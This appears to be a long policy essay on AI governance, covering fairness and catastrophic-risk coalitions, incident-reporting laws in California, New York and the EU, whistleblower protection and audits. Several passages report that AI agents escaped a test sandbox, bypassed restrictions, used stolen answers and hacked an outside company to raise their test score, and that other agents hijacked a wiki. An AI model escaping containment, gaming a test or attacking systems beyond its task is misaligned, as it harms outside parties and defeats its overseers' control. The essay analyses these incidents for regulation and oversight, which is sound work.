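The incidents are good evidence against part of this objection, since AI models have now got out of a test and attacked a real company without instructions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then got it by ordinary means. Sceptics have been wrong about some obstacles, but they may still be right about others.

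Critics also disagree about what caused the escape. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test software, are "notoriously insecure". OpenAI's sandbox could connect to a service for downloading software, so the company had never fully sealed it off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. On this view, OpenAI neglected established engineering practice, and the attack is little evidence that machines have a new ability to escape. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that wants America to prepare for human-level AI, agreed that companies should contain their models better but warned that even best practices might not be enough.

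Both views support a legal duty on developers. If Khlaaf is right, the law should require proper isolation during testing. According to Booth, no law yet governed the security of models that companies use internally. If Wildeford is right, developers would need proper isolation and more. The disagreement matters most in deciding what should happen when isolation fails. Better engineering would be enough if the test was badly isolated, but not if the model can defeat any isolation people know how to build.

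The incidents' bearing on extinction is much less clear. The models were acting to get a better test score, the immediate damage was limited, and Hugging Face noticed the attack. To cause extinction, AI would have to keep acting against people who were trying to stop it, and have some means of killing nearly everyone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reasonably asked what to expect from much more powerful models if people can't contain these. The incidents make loss of control more credible as a problem, but they can't justify a figure such as 90%.

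Others drew the opposite lesson about openness. According to Common Dreams, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the attack proved that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety, and he called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. Open-weight models would help defenders, but attackers could download them too.

### Disclosure first or a halt first

Catastrophic-risk researchers disagree about how much disclosure can achieve. Those who put transparency first want governments and outside experts to see what developers are doing, so that later rules are better informed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI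 auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions", and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a bridging organisation, called it "very much a step in the right direction". Both still wanted changes, according to their statements on Capitol Releases.

Those who want a halt first think that companies will keep building dangerous systems while publishing reports about them. When some observers praised OpenAI for its openness about the July attack, David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, replied, "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk." An auditor's finding that a model is unsafe may change nothing unless somebody has the power to stop the developer.

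Some proposals fall between the two. The company employees asked for tools to slow development, and a government could build these without deciding to use them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, sets out a policy path for delaying superintelligence. Organisations can also support both approaches. The Future of Life Institute did so in 2025, and MIRI's governance team welcomed a Senate bill on evaluating AI risks in the same month it proposed its treaty.

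Much of the disagreement is about time. Disclosure makes sense as a first step if governments will have several years to learn from it and tighten the rules, but it may come too late if superintelligence arrives sooner. Still, not everyone who fears superintelligence supports an immediate ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

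## The case for a shared programme and the objections to it

Some writers on AI policy think fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers should campaign together without first settling which harms matter most. Each group would support an instrument for its own reasons. A law protecting whistleblowers, for example, could cover an employee who reports a biased hiring model as well as one who reports that managers ignored a dangerous test result. A civil rights group and a group worried about extinction could both want that law without accepting each other's priorities.

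### Agreement without a shared theory

The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argued that law can work among people who disagree about basic values because they often reach an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they accept an outcome and a narrow reason for it but leave the deeper principles open. One of his examples was a law protecting endangered species, which people can support because they think humans have duties to nature, care about stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine. Another was strict liability, which people support on grounds of economic efficiency, fair distribution or basic rights.

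Sunstein contrasted this with the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstract principles. Abstract agreement is already common in AI policy, where almost everyone wants AI to be "accountable". A duty to report an accident within 15 days is the kind of particular Sunstein had in mind.

Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who must decide the cases before them, often quickly, whereas campaigners can stay out of a fight over a bill. His account therefore shows that people can and often do agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it, but not that advocacy groups should seek such agreements.

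In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argued that fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers should pursue a shared programme. They set two conditions for such cooperation. The underlying disagreement must be intractable, meaning that nobody is likely to resolve it soon or has time to argue it through, and the groups must share a practical problem that needs urgent action. Stix and Maas admitted that others might dispute whether AI policy met either condition.

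Five years later, the case for urgency is stronger, since OpenAI's models have attacked a real company. But the attack also suggests that parts of the disagreement were easier to settle than they looked in 2021. It was debatable then whether a model could break out of a test without being told to, and the attack has since shown that it can. The chance of extinction remains as hard to settle as before.

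Stix and Maas also assumed that experts have more influence when they act together. They gave three historical examples:

- In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology, and the field may have lost a chance to shape policy.
- In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to agree on standards for research that recombines DNA, which helped to inform public debate.
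- In the 1950s and 1960s natural and social scientists campaigned together against anti-ballistic missile systems, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them.

These examples make the assumption plausible, but three chosen cases can't establish it. The scientists at Asilomar were also setting standards for their own field, which is easier than persuading a legislature to regulate someone else's industry.

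Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on military AI, disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and tools that let governments or companies secretly shape what people believe. Most of these are policy areas rather than policy instruments.

### Two lists of shared proposals

Later writers were more specific. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* listed three proposals that the center thought would reduce both kinds of harm: legal liability, regulatory scrutiny throughout a product's development and use, and human oversight of automated systems. The paper took the wording of the first two from the April 2023 brief on general-purpose AI led by the AI Now Institute.

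That brief already had some support from both groups. According to the AI Now Institute, more than 50 people and institutions signed it alongside its lead authors. The signatories of *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and David Krueger, who later founded Evitable, but they signed as individuals. None of the nine institutional signatories worked mainly on catastrophic risk, so the brief was not quite a joint endorsement by organisations from both groups.

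The Center for AI Safety also overstated the brief by presenting it as a call for better "legal liability frameworks". Kak, Myers West and colleagues had only objected to legal disclaimers. They did not say whether an injured person should have to prove carelessness, or who should be able to sue. The two groups had agreed to close a loophole, but they had not agreed on a liability law.

Their reasons for wanting scrutiny differed too. The center said that rules on training data could reduce bias and protect copyright holders, and might also prevent a system from learning a goal its developers did not intend. It added that more oversight would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". The brief contained no call for slower research. A signatory who wanted better documentation of bias might not have wanted the delay that the same rule could also cause.

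On human oversight, the center quoted the European Union's proposed AI Act, which would let a person override a harmful decision. The center thought oversight could catch biased decisions and help people detect and disable hazardous systems. But a bank employee who reviews loan refusals needs different powers and training from an engineer who can shut down a model. One law could require both kinds of oversight, but it would need separate provisions for each.

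Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, made a longer list in August of the following year. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and they drew on their research and on conversations with advocates. They proposed:

- public-sector expertise: better salaries, properly funded agencies and faster hiring, so that companies can't outrun or manipulate regulators
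- measurement science: reproducible tests of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, to replace improvised tests that developers mostly run themselves
- third-party audits: certification of at least some of the AI systems that federal agencies buy, and a public body to supervise the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of public companies
- incident tracking: a public system with government funding and powers of investigation, like those in aviation
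- disclosure: information about training data, internal test results and risk management from companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety
- liability: clear rules under which developers of "unreasonably risky or harmful AI" pay for the damage.

Arnold and Toner's main argument for acting together was that fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers had the same opponents. A manifesto popular among technology investors had listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress, and Arnold and Toner thought that the feud between the two groups was helping industry lobbyists. They also thought that unlikely allies could have unusual influence in Washington. Bristow and colleagues described a related effect. When someone they call a "surprising validator" publicly agrees with the "other side", others who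 privately agree may realise that they are not alone.

Having the same opponents gives two groups a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show that they want the same law. Arnold and Toner wrote that both groups "already seem to agree in broad strokes" on liability, but they named no organisation or document on either side. Their list, like the center's, is best read as a prediction about what the two groups would later support.

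A prediction was right if organisations from both groups later asked for the instrument, in versions that one statute could largely satisfy. Better-paid regulators and better tests were safer predictions, since they impose no duty on any company and few people in either group would object to them. Liability was a bolder choice because both lists include it but leave the details open. The phrase "unreasonably risky" sounds closer to a negligence rule than to the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute requested for the most advanced systems that year.

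When Arnold and Toner published their list, SB 1047 was still before the California legislature, and its June version already required audits. Bills introduced from 2025 onwards are therefore a fairer test of their list. Neither list included licences, compute thresholds, pauses or a statute on disparate impact. These omissions are only weak evidence of where agreement would be harder to find, because neither list was meant to be complete.

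### Whether one side's framing would take over

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, raised an objection in November 2023, two weeks after Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Many fairness advocates had wanted such a broad definition, but *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) warned that it might leave them with nothing to ask for except "technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation". They would then lose the chance to challenge the surveillance and the declining power of workers that Chen thought made AI profitable.

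Chen cited the political scientist Naomi Murakawa to draw a parallel with the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, the phrase implied that lawful violence was acceptable, and the aim shifted from ending violence to modernising the police. Reformers then argued about whether officials had followed procedure, while America's prisons grew.

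A single historical parallel can't show that the same will happen with AI. But the narrowed agenda Chen described closely resembles the list Arnold and Toner published nine months later, which included audits, measurement and disclosure. If he was right, those items are easy to agree on partly because they leave the industry's business model unchanged.

His objection is stronger against campaigning under a shared name than against supporting the same bill. Data & Society had itself signed the AI Now Institute's brief in April, alongside Hendrycks and Anderljung, and the brief did not require Data & Society to call its concerns "safety". An organisation can support an audit law and still campaign for a ban on workplace surveillance. But its staff may have time for only one, and legislators who have just passed an audit law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

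The linguist Emily Bender rejected the idea of reconciliation more completely. In a 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, she called talk of a "schism" between the two groups ahistorical, since they had never been one field. This is a fair correction to anyone who talks of reuniting them, but it matters less for Stix and Maas, whose proposal works equally well for groups with no shared history.

A related worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from other AI risks, or "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that this would follow only if the total amount of attention were fixed. Interest in one kind of AI risk might instead make people more interested in AI risk generally. He cited one analysis in which attention to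 AI ethics rose during 2023, after two widely publicised letters on extreme risks, and an experiment in which reading about AI safety increased support for work on ethical problems. He considered neither conclusive.

Later evidence supports this view. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim directly. According to the University of Zurich, people remained aware of present threats even after encountering apocalyptic warnings. This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. It doesn't address Chen's concern about which remedies politicians would consider, and it provides little evidence about how foundations divide their money.

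Absorption could also happen in the opposite direction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A catastrophic-risk organisation that campaigned on those topics might win more supporters for laws about chatbots and layoffs, but those supporters would have no obvious reason to care about the security of an unreleased model. Fairness advocates might also suspect that the organisation had borrowed their issues without sharing their aims.

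### What happens when someone drafts the bill

Stix and Maas themselves recognised the risk of vagueness. They contrasted a certification scheme that specifies its safety tests with the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Agreement on the statement, they argued, would be a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome because it would discourage the groups from discussing their differences and still give legislators nothing to enact. They recommended keeping to concrete policies. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, similarly observed that people who disagree about an abstraction tend to move to something more specific.

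This advice is sound, but the two groups often disagree on the details. For example, a definition of "incident" broad enough for both would cover many more companies and probably draw more opposition. The bill's sponsor may then offer to drop one group's half of the definition, and that group will have to decide whether to keep supporting the bill.

Sunstein noted that legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only because they settled for vague words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and left others to specify them. An AI office with a loosely worded mandate might likewise be easier to achieve than a detailed statute. But the people who later write its rules may not share the aims of the groups that campaigned for it, and a small civil rights organisation could struggle to follow years of technical rule-making.

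Even a precise agreement can fail later. Stix and Maas called such agreements brittle, because the partners have not worked out when they would stop agreeing. Suppose both groups win a disclosure law and a developer then reports an alarming test result. One group may want a pause in development, and the other may think a pause would mostly protect the largest companies. Stix and Maas also worried that a quick agreement on one policy could end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy.

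### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways the fields of AI safety and AI ethics can deal with the tension between them. They developed the categories for research papers, most of which they classed as disengaged, but the categories also fit campaigning organisations reasonably well.

| Mode | What the two sides do | Possible benefit | Danger |
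|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit each other | Reveals conflicts over values, evidence and money | Personal attacks and caricature |
| Disengagement | Refuse to discuss the tension | Avoids divisive arguments and leaves time for other work | Stereotypes go unexamined |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share meetings and coalitions but keep separate agendas | Presents a united front to regulators | Each side may use the other's concerns as cover, and problems that involve both get missed |
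| Critical bridging | Map their disagreements and collaborate on selected problems | Produces lasting joint work | Real differences may collapse into false consensus |

An incompletely theorized agreement is closest to compartmentalised coexistence, since the partners set their deeper disagreement aside. Critical bridging is more demanding because they have to examine the points of friction and say which ones they can't resolve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer it for research problems that both fields face, but they do not claim that the two communities or their worldviews can or should merge. They also concede that bridging might sometimes dilute AI governance, in which case confrontation or separate work could be more useful.

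Predictive policing is a plausible case. If a group wants to abolish the software, arguing openly would at least make legislators aware that some of the people affected reject an audit as a solution. Licensing raises a different kind of conflict, because Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it could concentrate power, which is one of the AI Now Institute's main concerns. Neither side has misunderstood the other. If they form a coalition without discussing the issue, they may discover the conflict only when a legislator proposes an amendment and asks both for their position.

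## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

In 2024, Arnold and Toner listed incident tracking as common ground between fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers. A year later, California's SB 53, which had support from both groups, required frontier developers to report incidents. Few people would object to making a company tell the authorities when its AI system has done serious damage. But the two groups worry about different kinds of damage, and the American state laws on frontier models cover only the catastrophic kind.

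### How a reporting duty works

A law on incident reporting must specify which events trigger a report, who must file it, by when and with whom, who else may read it, and what the authority does next. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

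The report can be very short, but it must give the date of the incident, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The office must review the report and may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't obtain it under California's public records law. Instead, from 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information.

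A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

The design of an incident reporting system depends on its purpose. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, for lessons that might apply to AI. They distinguished between systems meant for learning from incidents and systems meant for holding someone accountable, and found that few do both. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake may keep quiet, so nobody learns from it. Wei and Heim thought a government with both aims might need separate systems.

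The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the EU's reporting rules. The Commission has tried to reduce the conflict between these aims by making clear that a company does not admit wrongdoing when it reports an incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This probably helps a little, but the regulator can still use a report to decide what to investigate.

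Catastrophic-risk researchers mostly want early warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* justified SB 53's reporting rule by arguing that governments need to intervene before incidents escalate into catastrophes. The Leadership Conference, which asked Congress for a right to sue and stronger enforcement, would presumably want reports of discrimination to lead to remedies for the people affected.

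### The rules in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's trained parameters without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control
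- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments, which brought the act closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

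The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers less time to report incidents than California does. They have 72 hours once they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The office that receives the reports can also write rules that require more information, including after an incident.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European AI Office. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious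 harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The state laws have no comparable clause on fundamental rights.

European reports on general-purpose models also contain much more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

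| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 for hiring and similar uses | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Breaches of fundamental rights | Not included | Not included | Included | Included |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
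| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authority | AI Office |

The reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to apply from August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 27 July. These amendments postponed the rules for hiring tools and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

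According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies only to three sections of the Act's chapter III. The reporting duty is in another chapter, but the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company that sells hiring software probably has no duty to report until the delay ends.

The amendments also changed who receives some reports. A company that built both a system and the general-purpose model underneath it will report to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Reports about a hiring tool that a small firm built on someone else's model would still go to the national authority.

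### Three events under the three laws

If an employer's screening software rejected most applicants over 50, neither California nor New York would require a report. Most hiring software isn't a frontier model, and even if it runs on one, age discrimination is not among the four kinds of reportable incident.

In the EU, the vendor might have to report from December 2027, since EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment. But under the Commission's draft guidance, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A vendor whose tool rejected older people at 100 companies would probably have to report, but might not if the same fault occurred at only one small company.

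A duty to report discrimination won't achieve much without a duty to test for it, because a vendor may not notice the problem. Unlike a break-in, which happens on a particular day, age discrimination shows up only when someone compares results for many applicants. A vendor that checked only its overall average, which looked fine in pymetrics' case, could honestly believe it had nothing to report.

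In a second case, AI agents escape from a test and break into an outside company's computers, but injure nobody. OpenAI's models did roughly this to Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the state laws, a break-in of this kind could be reportable only as deception, since the other three kinds of incident require actual harm. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for deception soon after the attack:

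- deceptive techniques against the developer: the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available way to finish the task. The public accounts did not show whether they had hidden what they were doing.
- outside a test designed to produce the behaviour: this was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
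- materially higher catastrophic risk: this was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and a mass-casualty event would be several steps away.

They concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report. The state later said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the definition, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out, a developer needs much of the information that a report is supposed to provide before it can tell whether it has to file one.

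OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say the Act required this but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One problem, which Küsters noted in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Of the two models in the attack, only GPT-5.6 Sol had been released, so OpenAI's duty to report may have come from that model's involvement. A test that used only unreleased models would be harder to bring under the Act.

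In Europe too, reporting rules are unclear for incidents without measurable harm. OpenAI filed another report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki but stolen nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that unintended behaviour without concrete consequences has no obvious reporting deadline. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape from tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

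In the third case, a model contributes to mass casualties. If it gave expert help to a terrorist working with a virus that killed 60 people, all three laws would require a report, and New York's deadline would fall 12 days before California's. The authorities would already know about the deaths, but perhaps not about the model's role.

The state laws can miss even attacks that kill many people. Wei and Heim list explosives attacks among the crimes that general-purpose AI has already helped people plan. If a chatbot helped someone kill 60 people with an ordinary bomb, the developer would probably not have to report it in California or New York, because the bomb is not one of the four types of weapon in the definition and the model neither acted without human oversight nor evaded anyone's control. The EU's definition covers any death that the system led to, even indirectly.

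A fairness advocate can support "incident reporting" in California and get a system that never receives a report of discrimination. EPIC welcomed the law, but it also worries about national security and may not have expected the system to cover discrimination. In America, fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers both support incident reporting but mostly don't agree on which events should be reported. They could still move to parallel endorsement, since one EU statute covers both breaches of fundamental rights and mass casualties, though it needed two reporting channels to do so.

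### Near misses, publication and reports from the public

Near misses matter more for catastrophic risk than for discrimination. Biased decisions happen often enough for regulators to learn from past cases, but regulators need to learn how to prevent engineered pandemics before one happens. In a setback for SB 53's supporters, amendments made just before the bill passed limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted.

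Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover loss of control and model theft even if nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological capabilities. They also want it to cover models that companies use only internally. This broader reporting duty would produce more reports, so they suggest keeping most of them brief and periodic, with more demanding disclosures for a narrower set of events. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

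Interest in near misses extends beyond catastrophic-risk researchers. Wei and Heim cite Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, who proposed a voluntary reporting system like the one in American aviation. For a hiring tool, the nearest equivalent of a near miss would be a vendor catching a biased model before any employer used it. The vendor might report it if it did not fear a penalty.

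The case for secrecy also depends on the harm. California's legislators kept incident reports confidential because the reports might contain information that threatens public safety. This makes sense for a report that describes how a model got out of its sandbox, but much less sense for one about age discrimination, because the rejected applicants need to know about the discrimination before they can complain or sue.

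Confidentiality also hinders work on catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need some confidentiality, but they say that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack. Those experts could not have done so from a yearly summary of anonymised incidents. There are so few frontier developers that such a summary may also have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

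Developers are not always the first to learn of an incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its models closely.

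Reports from outsiders could help identify AI incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's records. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and many government agencies because harm from pesticides, like harm from general-purpose AI, can turn up almost anywhere.

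Both state laws let members of the public report a critical safety incident. The offices must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Wei and Heim attribute a stronger version to the algorithmic auditing researcher Deborah Raji and colleagues, in which citizens' reports could lead to audits by a regulator. This suits fairness advocates' aims better than an early-warning system does, if people know an AI system was involved.

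Fairness advocates now formally advise on the EU's AI rules. In November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement and recent incidents.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to demand them. The AI Incident Database, for example, invites the public to submit alleged incidents, then filters and publishes them. It covers both unfair treatment and accidents, so it is closer than any state law to a shared system for fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers. But Wei and Heim found that such databases often lack the detail engineers need to prevent a repeat, and do little for accountability beyond raising awareness of the harm. Most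 of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, which suggests that companies have not yet adopted it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD 2026) classified the July attack as an incident, but California's authorities, using SB 53's definition, did not. The entry has the same date as OpenAI's announcement, and the monitor would have had no news to collect if neither company had spoken publicly. It also can't pick up a biased hiring tool until a journalist writes about it. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems other than independent databases.

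### Whistleblower protection

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not reported, or that the law does not require it to report. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information, or from using a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's disclosure and reporting rules. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists.

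The protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. An employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the whistleblower monthly updates, and tell their directors about the disclosures every quarter.

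But the provisions cover few people, only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a company's safety team would qualify, while an engineer on another team who saw an alarming result might not. Contractors have no protection under these provisions because the late amendments excluded them. Their exclusion could matter to both groups, since an outside tester might discover a dangerous capability and a contract worker labeling training data might notice that it is biased.

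Neither kind of bias report would meet SB 53's test. California's general whistleblower law, which still applies to employees outside the special rules, protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. It therefore already gives some protection to an employee who discovers unlawful age discrimination. It is less useful to someone who thinks a model is dangerous, because building a dangerous model may be legal. Catastrophic-risk researchers therefore needed a special law more than fairness advocates did.

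The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. The EU's AI Act applies the existing Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive covers contractors as well as employees.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would combine more of what the two groups might want. As introduced, it would protect current employees, former employees and contractors. They could report security failures that might let someone steal AI technology, a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial danger to public safety, health or national security, or any violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI.

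Federal law prohibits age discrimination in employment, so the federal bill could protect someone who reported a hiring tool that broke that law, as well as someone who reported an escaped agent. Fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers could therefore each endorse the bill's wording for their own reasons, though the wording alone is not evidence that they have. An engineer who reported a lawful system because they thought it treated older applicants unfairly would probably have no protection under either the federal bill or SB 53.

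## Independent audits and access for outside researchers

Whistleblower laws depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to speak, while an independent audit gives an outsider the job of finding and reporting problems. The Leadership Conference and Anderljung and colleagues both asked for audits, but the word covers three different kinds of examination. The kind legislators usually write into bills on frontier models is probably not the one either group cares about most.

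### Three kinds of audit

An outcome test compares how a system treats different groups of people. If 200 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and hiring software selects 60 from one group (30%) and 100 from the other (50%), the ratio of the selection rates is 0.6, well below the customary threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times. If each group had only ten applicants and the software selected three from one and five from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The auditor needs to know each applicant's group and what the software decided, but doesn't need to see inside the model.

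A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whoever is using it. The tester sets tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and compares the results with a threshold, often one set by the developer. According to *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level, meaning that a revised version might soon cut the cost of a serious cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The evaluation does not compare groups of people, and the tester needs the model rather than a list of applicants.

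A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed a set of rules. If a developer has promised in its safety plan to test every three months whether its models help with bioweapons, the auditor looks for records of those tests. The audit's value depends on the rules, since a company that promised very little could pass easily.

One statute could require all three, with common rules on who counts as independent. But a law that requires only one may give one of the groups nothing it wants. The two groups therefore both support audits but agree on little about what an audit should examine.

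### Whether audits crowd out stronger rules

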